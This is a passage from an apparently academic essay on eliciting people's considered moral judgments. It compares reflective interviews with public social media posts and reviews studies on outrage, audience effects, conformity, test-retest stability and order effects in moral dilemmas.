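A consistent set of judgments can still be terrible. Someone who believes that women should obey their husbands may judge every case the same way and have a principle that covers them all. The interviewer would find no conflict, and Beisbart and colleagues' model could give this person a perfect score before the interview began.

Defenders of the method have several replies. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Some philosophers say that starting commitments must have some credibility of their own, and Daniels's wide version would also expose this person to rival theories and to facts about women's lives. These replies help but may not be enough for someone whose background beliefs are equally bad. The problem is less serious if the aim is only to find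 out what a person thinks, because the interview would then have reported a bad view accurately, but it would be a serious mistake to treat that report as good moral advice.

Different people may also reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every individual reaches an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of them. This weakens the hope that reflection will end moral disagreement, but it matters little for eliciting one person's values, since people can value different things. It would be more worrying if the same person could reach different equilibria depending on how the interview went.

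The order of the cases could easily have this effect. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it less acceptable to divert a trolley if they had already considered pushing a man in front of one. If Mara had heard about the surgeon first, she might have begun with "never kill one person to save others" and then refused to pull the switch. The interviewer would then have recorded a different principle from the same three cases. As with arguments, it would help to show all the cases together or to repeat the interview in another order. If her answers differ, the interviewer should report both, because neither order is correct.

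It is hardest to rule out that people revise their answers just to look consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a working paper on experiments like Nielsen and Rehbeck's, describes them as involving a kind of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to check for this by offering participants the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. People selected these absurd rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But that doesn't show how they reacted when a researcher later pointed out their contradictions.

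As a different check, Benjamin and colleagues asked students about half of the time to reconsider answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46.0 per cent of inconsistent ones. This shows that they didn't change answers merely because someone asked, but it doesn't rule out that they wanted to look consistent, since changing one of two consistent answers could have created a conflict. Stronger evidence is that students kept violating one of the theory's rules, which concerns whether things that might have happened, but didn't, should affect a choice. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they should have followed that rule too.

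A more direct test would be for the interviewer to tell some people that two of their judgments conflict when they don't, and then ask what they want to change. If Mara replied that she saw no conflict between sending the boat to five swimmers and protecting the surgeon's patient, her other revisions would be easier to trust. The interviewer would have good reason to doubt those revisions if she apologised and changed one of the two judgments. The interviewer would then have to tell her about the deception, so that she didn't leave with a view she had adopted only to resolve a conflict that didn't exist.

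## Considered answers and public posts compared

A researcher can collect millions of moral opinions from social media and forums without interviewing anybody. But much of this text resembles the slogans that Klingefjord and colleagues designed values cards to replace, and people write it knowing that others will read it. If these posts matched what their writers would say on reflection, there would be little reason to make people wait, give reasons or compare cases.

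To compare the two directly, researchers would ask the same people the same question twice, once in a post to their usual followers and once in private after structured reflection. Half should post first and half should reflect first, because people who have just taken a position in public may go on defending it. A control group should answer in private both times, to measure test-retest change. Both answers should include a rating on the same scale, so that researchers don't have to guess how strongly people feel from the wording of their posts.

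Suppose the ratings show how wrong people think an act is. The average post could differ from the average considered answer for three reasons:

average post − average considered answer = audience effect + posting effect + reflection effect.

- The audience effect is the difference between what authors post and what they would say in a quick private answer.
- The posting effect arises because some people post a lot and others never do. It is the difference between the authors' quick private answers, counting each author once per post, and everyone's quick private answers.
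- The reflection effect is the difference between everyone's quick private answers and their considered ones.

Comparing one person's considered answers with their own public posts removes the effect of who chooses to post, although people still choose which subjects to post about. Most of the relevant studies measured only one of the effects that make considered answers differ from public posts, so any conclusion about the total difference is partly an inference.

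### Asking authors how they felt

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, came fairly close to running half of the ideal test. They used software to find tweets about contentious American politics, such as the 2020 presidential election, and sent the writers a private message within 15 minutes asking how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. In two studies, 333 writers answered. Other people then read the tweets without the writers' names and rated how outraged each writer had been.

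On a seven-point scale, readers rated tweet authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors themselves did. This happened in both studies, and again when 350 new readers rated the second set of tweets. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reproduced the results after correcting an error that had duplicated some observations.

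The gap could mean that authors wrote more angrily than they felt, or that readers saw anger that wasn't there. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. But readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more (a correlation of about 0.2), while the authors' history of receiving likes for outrage did not predict the gap. This suggests that readers caused at least part of the gap. A researcher who infers people's values from their posts could make the same mistake.

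Misreading individual posts can also lead people to misjudge a whole group. In another experiment, 600 people each saw one of two simulated feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported similar levels of outrage, but earlier readers had greatly overestimated the outrage behind the tweets in one feed. People who saw that feed rated the group's outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the other feed. The researchers had picked the tweets to produce a large difference, so an ordinary feed would probably mislead people less.

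None of this measures the effect of reflection. The people who posted had only a few minutes to calm down, and the researchers asked about their feelings, not their moral judgments. Someone can stop being angry about a politician's lie and still think it was wrong.

### Posts and private questionnaires

*Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, compared 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kennedy and colleagues found that people's language reflected their moral concerns, but some concerns more clearly than others.

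Public posts can be hard to interpret. In *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) compared the moral concerns people reported with how often their posts used words from a moral dictionary. People who said they cared more about care or purity used more words for virtues. Those who said they cared more about authority used fewer words for vices, so frequent complaints about bad behaviour would have suggested weaker concern for authority.

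In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) give a better idea of how strong the match is. They first asked 767 people online to "really stand back" and write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people also wrote about everything they had done in the past week and completed the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire that scores ten broad values such as tradition, achievement and benevolence.

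The researchers looked for words that often appeared together in the essays and found 16 themes. One theme included "honest", "trust" and "lie". A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that came from it. Even in these essays, the themes matched the questionnaire only weakly. People who wrote more about honesty, for example, scored slightly higher on benevolence.

The match was weaker still among 1,260 Facebook users who had completed the questionnaire. For nine of the 16 themes, including honesty and empathy, none of the ten values explained even 1 per cent of the variation between people (a correlation of 0.1). This is not very surprising, because people writing about dinner or a birthday aren't trying to list their values. Counting words is also a crude method, because it doesn't distinguish a person who admires honesty from one who often writes "to be honest".

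Boyd and colleagues think that the questionnaire is part of the problem. Themes from the values essays were linked to 14 of the 27 kinds of everyday activity that people described, whereas questionnaire scores were linked to only six. So people's own words may reveal more about how they live than ratings do. But each person wrote one essay about their values and another about their activities, and someone who likes writing about their children will probably mention them in both. That could create a link even if the values essay was no better than the questionnaire at revealing what the person cared about.

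The values essays come closest in this research to private reflection, but different people wrote the essays and the Facebook posts. Comparing essays and posts by the same person would have been more informative. A quick questionnaire may itself be a poor guide to considered values, so its weak match with the posts does not show that posts are a poor guide to them.

Correlations also cannot show whether people exaggerate. If everyone sounded two points more severe in public than in private, the correlation would be perfect, because the differences between people would stay the same. The posts might still be good enough for ranking people, but they would overstate how wrong each person thinks something is by two points.

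### Writing for an audience

Social media shows people how many others liked each of their posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied whether this feedback changes what people post next. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. A tweet counted as outrage if its author seemed to be reacting to a moral violation with an emotion such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them.

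People posted more outrage after a day on which their outrage had earned more likes and shares. If someone who usually got five likes or shares got ten for an outraged tweet, the model predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from them the next day. The effect is small but could accumulate. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and how many followers they had, but they could not control who received likes. Another event, such as a scandal that grew over several days, might have increased both the likes and the outrage, although the result remained when the researchers adjusted for events on particular days.

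They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new social network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. If most of the tweets they had seen were outraged, the odds of choosing outrage on their first turn were about five to one. If all had been neutral, they tended to choose the neutral tweet. Participants also learned from the likes they received.

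These experiments show that people quickly learn what an audience rewards. But the researchers told participants to earn as many likes as possible and gave them only ready-made tweets, so the results don't show that people normally say things they don't believe. Brady and colleagues also point out that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself. Someone whose outraged posts do well may just post more of the outrage they already feel.

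Strong language does seem to spread further on Twitter. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, earlier work by Brady's team found that each additional word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20 per cent. Someone who thought about an issue for an hour and concluded "It's complicated, and I can see both sides" could accurately report their considered judgment in a tweet, but it would contain no such words and would probably be shared less.

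Some people also talk about morality to raise their own standing, which the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call moral grandstanding. In-Mind's *Digital moral distortion*, an overview for general readers, lists status-seeking among the influences that can harm moral judgment online. In 2019, Joshua Grubbs and co-authors, including Tosi and Warmke, published a questionnaire that measures two versions of this motive, the desire to be admired for one's moral views and the desire to shame or dominate people who disagree. People who scored higher reported more conflict with others over moral and political issues.

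The questionnaire relies on people to admit their motives, and it doesn't compare what they say in public with what they think in private. It also cannot easily separate vanity from conviction. A person who hopes their posts will inspire others would score higher on the first motive, but many sincere campaigners hope for that too.

The clearest evidence that people change a moral judgment to suit an audience comes from sacrificial dilemmas. In a 2018 paper, Sarah Rom and Paul Conway reported that people correctly expect to seem warm if they refuse to kill one person to save several, and competent if they agree. When the situation made one of these impressions more desirable, participants changed their public answers to fit it, but not their private ones.

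This comparison comes close to measuring the audience effect directly, because the only difference was who would see the answer. But participants had little reason to care about a fictional trolley, and they may not shift as easily on abortion or on how to treat a friend. The private answers also did not come from structured reflection.

### A few people write most of the posts

Even if every post were sincere, a collection of posts would mostly represent the people who post a lot. In 2019, the Pew Research Center reported that 10 per cent of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets about national politics. Many political tweets, though not all, are also about moral questions.

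Offensive replies show a similar, though weaker, pattern. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports how often Twitter users wrote replies that an algorithm flagged as offensive during a six-week experiment. In the group that used Twitter as normal, the paper's figures imply that about 9 per cent of users wrote about 34 per cent of the flagged replies. The 62 per cent who wrote only one flagged reply produced 30 per cent of the total. Everyone in this group had written at least one, so the users who wrote most of the offensive replies must be a smaller share of all Twitter users than of this group.

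Suppose that 90 people rate an act 4 out of 7 for wrongness and post about it once each, while another ten rate it 7 and post ten times each (invented figures). The average person gives it 4.3. The average post gives it

(90 × 4 + 100 × 7) / 190 ≈ 5.6.

A researcher who averaged the posts would overestimate by 1.3 points how wrong people think the act is, even though nobody has exaggerated. Counting each author once would correct the error in this example, but it would still leave out people who never post, who may be silent because they are unsure or disagree with what they read.

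The heavy posters can also influence everyone else. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a small group of condemners could grow as other people see their posts and join in, though this is a proposal for future experiments. If so, waiting for more people to comment would not necessarily give a researcher a more representative set of opinions.

A similar problem arises with a single person, who may post about some concerns and not others. A nurse who writes every week about cruelty to animals may care just as much about her patients but be unable to discuss them in public, so her posts don't show that animals matter more to her.

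### A prompt before posting

The experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, which involved 219,052 Twitter users in early 2021, also tested whether people would change a post if they had a chance to reconsider it. When someone in the treatment group tried to send a flagged reply, Twitter showed them the text and asked if they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The control group never saw the prompt.

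The next table shows the outcomes per 100 prompted replies. The researchers estimated the last three figures from a random sample of 100 revised replies.

| Outcome | Replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Revised and less offensive | 8 |
| Revised and equally offensive | 13 |
| Revised and more offensive | 1 |

The prompt led people to withdraw or soften about one reply in six. Many of the other revisions were trivial, such as replacing letters in a swear word with asterisks. Over the six weeks, users in the treatment group sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than the control group. Treated users were also less likely to write more offensive replies later. For example, about 13 per cent fewer people wrote five or more.

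The prompt had more effect than most short delays have had on private moral judgments, but besides delaying people, it warned them that someone might object to what they had written. A user who cancelled a reply may have thought better of it, or may have worried about punishment. The asterisks look more like an attempt to get past the algorithm than a change of mind. Katsaros and colleagues did not ask people why they made their changes, and they say future research should. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

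The researchers had expected the prompt to prevent regrets, so that people would later delete fewer tweets. Both groups deleted about 18 tweets per user, with no detectable difference between them. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people regret most of their hasty replies, because the figure includes deletions of every kind of tweet and could hide a small change in deletions of offensive ones.

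These revisions also don't show that people changed their moral judgments. Someone who drafts "You're a disgusting liar" and sends "That isn't true, and you know it" has become more polite but still accuses the other person of lying. The experiment shows that a short interruption can change how some people express themselves in public, but it is still unknown whether it brings the content of their posts closer to what they would say after real reflection.

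### Seeing how other people voted

People who post on a forum have often read other people's verdicts first. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how reading those verdicts affects private judgments. The study used 135 real disputes from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. In one dispute, the poster had not told their partner about being a millionaire.

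Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users had agreed with them, some saw how certain the people on each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task about the topic of the dispute. Nobody saw any arguments. Everyone then judged the same disputes again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weaker if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as stronger if they kept it and became more confident. The figures for stronger judgments leave out people who were already as confident as the scale allowed.

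| Information shown | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How the verdicts divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw only how the verdicts divided, 27.3 per cent of judgments became weaker when most Reddit users disagreed, compared with 7.9 per cent when most agreed. The Reddit users would never see these answers, so other people's verdicts can influence someone even when that person is answering in private. If a researcher asks a regular reader of the forum for a considered judgment, the answer may already reflect how the forum voted.

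Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help people in the minority resist the majority, but their evidence is mixed. When people saw both kinds of information, those in the minority weakened slightly less often if their own side sounded at least as certain as the other (18.1 compared with 20.3 per cent), though the difference was not significant. The difference was much clearer among people in the majority (4.0 compared with 11.7 per cent), who had less pressure to resist.

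A person who becomes less sure after learning that most people disagree may be sensible or just conforming. Chen and colleagues don't claim the judgments improved. One participant wrote that an almost even vote had left them "a little uncertain either way", which is a reasonable response if they hadn't realised the question was difficult. But the vote gave them no new reasons, and the voters could all have overlooked the same thing. The experiment also measured only the immediate response.

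An interviewer can avoid some of this influence by asking for a judgment before mentioning what other people think. If someone has already read the forum's verdict, the interviewer could ask them to explain what the other side might have noticed, which would at least give them something to consider besides how many people disagree.

### Private answers also have an audience

People's private answers can also be shaped by how they want to be seen. The people who posted the tweets reported their outrage to Brady and colleagues in a message to an account called Yale Social Media Research. Some may have understated it to seem reasonable to a university. If so, that understatement would explain part of the 0.6-point gap, rather than exaggerated tweets or careless readers.

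Anonymous questionnaires don't fully solve this problem. Boyd and colleagues argue that questionnaires record people's theories about themselves, and a person can want to think of themselves as generous even if nobody else will see the answer. A chatbot is also an audience, particularly if the person knows researchers will read the conversation. People in the values-card trial were saying how ChatGPT should respond to somebody else, so some may have given the answer they thought the public would accept.

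Public statements can be sincere too. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, a philosophical paper, describes indignation as a way of showing others which moral norms one is committed to. This helps people find friends who share their values, and those friendships would not work very well if everyone were pretending.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. The difference was larger among those with a personal motivation to take part. This fits the idea that some people put their names to angry comments because they believe in the cause and want others to know it. But the study can't show that using a real name makes people more aggressive or more honest, because commenters chose whether to be anonymous,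 and the most committed may have been both angrier and more willing to be identified.

Rawls would exclude many public posts from considered judgments because their authors stand to gain or lose by them. That is a good reason to distrust a post that wins its author easy approval, but a weaker one when the author stands to lose by it. If a man tells his hunting club that he now thinks hunting is wrong, his friends have better evidence that he means it than a researcher would get from a tick on an anonymous form, though he may still have made up his mind in a hurry.

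A researcher could tell people, at random, that their answers will go to friends, to strangers or to nobody, and then compare the answers. If the answers were similar, the audience would probably matter little for that question. If they differed, the anonymous answers would not necessarily be the considered ones. Someone who has thought for months about giving up meat may tell their friends that eating it is wrong, but admit on an anonymous form that they aren't sure. They may have told their friends because they had decided what kind of person they wanted to be and hoped their friends would hold them to it.

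## Whether considered answers last and whether they are better

A surprisingly large share of people change their answer when they are simply asked the same question again, so researchers need to know the rate of this test-retest change before they can say how much effect a reflection procedure had.

### How often people change when merely asked again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, including the footbridge and transplant cases. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with new names for the characters so that the stories would seem less familiar.

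On average, 49 per cent of people gave a dilemma a different rating the second time, and 14 per cent (8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma) moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. Another 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma, so a few careless people could not have produced all of these changes. Most of those who switched did so on only one or two dilemmas.

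Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. Among the 241 participants who came back for a third session, those who had already switched sides on a dilemma were more likely to switch again. Only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and some of those people's ratings had not changed.

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to the statements in each of two moral questionnaires. This suggests that the dilemmas don't exaggerate how unstable moral judgments are, even though they are unusually difficult.

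In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated their questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks because they were concerned that AI systems often learn people's moral preferences from surveys each person takes only once. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, using facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had been waiting. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session among dozens of others, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

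In the larger of their two studies, the analysis covered 52 people. When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. For the three pairs that divided opinion, they departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. The smaller study covered 19 people and had only one pair that really divided them, with a rate of 10 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, which is wider than the averages in its tables.)

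These rates are not directly comparable with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's. If someone makes their usual choice with probability *p* each time, the chance that two of their answers differ is

2*p*(1 − *p*).

A person who makes the same choice nine times out of ten will give different answers 18 per cent of the time when asked twice. Allowing for how much participants varied, the results for the three divisive pairs imply that two answers from the same person would differ roughly 17 to 20 per cent of the time, which is near the top of the range for the sacrificial dilemmas.

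Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over their unusual choices than their usual ones (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair). They also saw a message showing which patient they were about to choose and could go back, but they did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

A better explanation is that many of the choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about the patients. People's choices between two patients were less stable when those weights made the patients nearly equal. Someone who thinks two patients have about the same claim to a kidney still has to pick one, and may pick the other tomorrow without having changed their values. Letting people answer that it's a tie would be more accurate.

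The researchers also trained statistical models to predict people's choices. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Models of two different people agreed about 73 per cent of the time, although those models had more data to learn from. Even models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement came from the modelling. Still, one session seems to be a rather poor record of how a person's moral choices differ from other people's.

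### How many changes are due to reflection

Suppose that 100 people answer a question twice with nothing in between, and 18 of them change their answer. Another 100 people go through a reflection procedure between their two answers, and 27 change (invented figures). The excess is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.27 × 0.73/100) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 5.9, or about −2.5 to 20.5 points. So the procedure might have led a fifth of people to change their answers, or it might have had no effect on how many did.

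If the true rates are 18 and 27 per cent, the number of people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.09² ≈ 334.

Here 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If the true excess were half as large, each group would need about 1,250 people. Few experiments on reflection have groups close to that size.

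The excess may also understate how many changes reflection caused, because reflection could keep some people from changing their answers while leading others to change theirs. If it prevented half of the 18 changes that would have happened without it, it must have caused 18 of the 27 changes, not just 9. The comparison also can't show which people changed because of reflection. To find out, researchers could ask each person the same question several times before the procedure and several times after. Someone who says "wrong" four times before it and "acceptable" four times after it was probably not just wavering.

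An average can hide all of these changes. The next table continues the example by splitting them by direction.

| | Asked twice | Reflected in between |
|---|---|---|
| Said "acceptable" at first | 50 | 50 |
| Changed from "acceptable" to "wrong" | 9 | 13 |
| Changed from "wrong" to "acceptable" | 9 | 14 |
| Said "acceptable" at the end | 50 | 51 |

One and a half times as many people changed their answers in the group that reflected as in the other group, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The final figures were 50 per cent in one group and 51 in the other, so a researcher who compared only those would probably conclude that reflection has no effect.

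Kneer and colleagues' experiments, like most experiments on deadlines and delays, compared separate groups of people. Their null results are evidence that a short wait does not shift people's answers in a common direction. They don't rule out that some people changed their answers, but they give no reason to think that many did.

### Four possible marks of a better answer

Reflection can change an answer without improving it. As De Neys pointed out, the footbridge dilemma has no established correct answer, so researchers need some other sign that the later answer is better. They can measure four obvious candidates without assuming which moral answer is right, but each depends on a smaller assumption.

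| Mark | What to measure | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How many people give the same answer weeks later | They have learned nothing relevant since |
| Resistance to order and wording | How much answers differ between versions of the same questions | The differences between versions give no reason to answer differently |
| Later endorsement | How many people prefer their considered answer to their first one | The later self is in a better position to judge |
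| Fit with conduct | How well answers predict what people do | People were free to act on their answers |

### Stability over weeks

If reflection helps people work out what they think, their answers should vary less afterwards. An answer that changes every week is also hard to act on.

But people's judgments can be very stable without much reflection. Participants in the kidney study nearly always repeated their choices in the easy cases, which typically took them five or six seconds. Prejudices can last a lifetime, and false answers from the choice-blindness experiments still had some influence a week later.

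There is also little sign that reflective people give more stable answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking, and performance on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of these predicted whether people would change their ratings, but people who enjoyed thinking were slightly more likely to switch sides, and those who did well on the puzzles were slightly less likely to.

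A direct test would be to ask people the same question again a month after a reflection procedure. If 90 per cent repeated their answer, compared with 82 per cent of people who had answered without the procedure (invented figures), the procedure would seem to have made answers steadier. But people who had spent an hour discussing a question might just remember what they had said. Asking about new cases that raise the same issue would make memory less of a problem.

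Someone may also change their answer because the considerations are evenly balanced. A procedure that made such a person pick a side and stick to it would score well on stability but give a less accurate account of what they think.

### Resistance to order and wording

A person's view of the switch case in the trolley problem shouldn't depend on whether they have just read the footbridge case. Philosophers are an obvious group to test, because they have spent years thinking about such cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

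The same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tried to eliminate the effect in a larger experiment in 2015, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine variations of each case or other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. This half took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others did, so the instructions made some difference.

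Everyone rated the switch case and one other, in which someone either pushes a man in front of a runaway boxcar or drops him through a trap door. They then chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read the equivalent number who would "die".

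| Response | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated pushing the man and flipping the switch the same | 24% (switch case first) | 45% (pushing first) |
| Rated dropping the man and flipping the switch the same | 46% (switch case first) | 70% (dropping first) |
| Chose the risky programme, philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Chose the risky programme, others | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

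These figures combine people who were told to reflect with people who were not, because the researchers found no sign that reflection made the gaps smaller. The experiment was large enough to detect even a fairly small reduction. Reflection did make people more likely to judge the two trolley cases differently. Among those told to reflect, 39 per cent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases still influenced those told to reflect just as much.

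Expertise didn't make people less sensitive to the order of the cases either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order than the rest, so a person's claim to have a settled view isn't a very good guide to how stable that view is.

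In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, but in 2015 it made no clear difference. The effects of order on judgments about particular cases seem more robust, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post about later research, says other studies have confirmed them.

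The reflection in this experiment was still fairly limited. Nobody questioned the participants or showed them that their answers depended on the order. The comparison group also took some time to think, typically spending 49 seconds on the first trolley case. The experiment therefore shows that a bit more thought did not protect educated people from these effects, but it did not test whether a long interview could.

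Like the experiments on delays, that study compared groups. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such designs alone cannot show how far framing influences moral judgments, and they gave the same people more than one version of a question. An interviewer would also need to ask each person more than one version.

Some of the influence may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster people read about, but choices there were closer to an even split. The order of cases may also have a reasonable influence, since someone who has just thought about pushing a man may notice for the first time that the switch kills somebody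 too. If that is a useful lesson, people who have considered both cases and had a chance to revise both ratings should end up with similar answers, whichever case they saw first.

A person's answers can also stay the same in every question order because the person is inflexible. Someone who thinks all killing is equally wrong will give the same answers whichever question comes first, and may never have considered another view. So although sensitivity to order is a good reason to distrust an answer, its absence is a much weaker reason to trust one.

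### The person's own later endorsement

If someone has seen both their original answer and their considered one, knows how their answer changed, and still prefers the considered one, a researcher would need a very good reason to overrule them.

People may, however, just prefer whatever they said most recently. If 85 per cent of people who changed their answer after reflecting preferred the new one, that result would be much less impressive if 80 per cent of people who changed when merely asked again also preferred theirs (both figures are invented). A researcher could partly correct for this recency bias by waiting a few weeks and then showing people both answers without saying which came first.

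Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that people can't always remember whether they changed their minds, so it would be better to show them a record of what they said than to ask them to recall it.

It is less clear why the later self should have the final say. Someone may be an idealist at 20 and a cynic at 50, and each may be sure the other is wrong. The older person has more experience, but may also have spent 30 years getting used to things they were right to object to.

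### Fit with later conduct

People can say almost anything in an interview, so their answers are more credible if they also act on them. In the meat-ethics trials, students who had read and discussed the arguments disapproved of meat more and bought less of it. However, Wilson's students were less happy with their chosen posters if they had analysed their reasons before choosing, which suggests that this kind of reflection can make people worse at predicting what they will want.

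*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises the researchers' own studies, in which professional ethicists behaved no better, on average, than other professors. If a career of moral reflection makes little difference to how people act, half an hour of it may not do much either. But the studies compared groups of professors and did not test a reflection procedure. People who worry about their own conduct might also be more likely to become ethicists, in which case the profession could have improved their behaviour without making it better than that of other professors.

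More reflective people seem to pay more attention to evidence. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, gave 473 adults four puzzles with tempting wrong answers and then asked them to explain what they would do in two everyday situations. In one, a doctor has prescribed a drug that an online influencer warns against. The odds that people planned to check good sources about the drug were 19 per cent higher for each extra puzzle they solved. In the other, an unhelpful friend disrupts the plans for a birthday dinner, and people who solved more puzzles were more likely to rebuke the friend harshly.

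This finding is a correlation between two kinds of answer, so it can't show that reflecting improves anyone's conduct. The rebukes are also hard to score as better or worse, because someone would have to judge how much the friend deserved them. Weatherhead and colleagues had predicted that reflective people would be more willing to criticise someone who breaks a norm, while Gouiran and Cova found that reflective people were more lenient about minor wrongdoing.

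People can also fail to act on a good answer. A smoker who thinks carefully and decides to quit may still be smoking a month later because they are addicted to nicotine. If they had said that smoking was fine, their answer would have matched their behaviour. Asking whether they regret smoking would be useful, since regret would suggest that they still hold the considered answer but are having trouble acting on it.

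### Whether reflection is reliable at all

None of these marks shows that an answer is true. In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, Hilary Kornblith disputes many philosophers' assumption that beliefs are more likely to be true if they survive reflection. He thinks a way of forming beliefs should be judged only by whether it reliably leads to the truth, and he gives two reasons to doubt that reflection does.

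His first argument is a regress. Suppose a belief counts as knowledge only after the person has reflected on it and approved it. The approval is itself a belief, so the person would have to reflect on it too, then on the belief that results, and so on without end. If some beliefs can do without this check, it is unclear why the first one couldn't.

His second argument comes from psychology. In one experiment, shoppers were about four times as likely to choose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display as those at the left, but they said they chose them for the knit or the workmanship. Similarly, Kornblith thinks that people who examine their own beliefs often miss what influenced them, find reasons to approve of what they already think, and come away more confident but no more accurate.

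Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020), in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, reply that reflection often does make beliefs more reliable. People can recall past experiences, look for patterns, and adjust what they do in new situations. If this helps often enough, reflection is worth having even though it is fallible and nobody can check every belief. This seems a fair answer to the regress, but it leaves open how often reflection helps with moral questions, where people rarely get clear feedback on whether they were right.

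In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) accepts for the sake of argument the psychological claim that people are bad at identifying the reasons behind their beliefs, but denies that reflection requires identifying them. He imagines a detective who believes the butler is guilty but doesn't know why he believes it. If the detective goes back over the evidence and finds that it points to someone else, he can correct his mistake without discovering what caused it.

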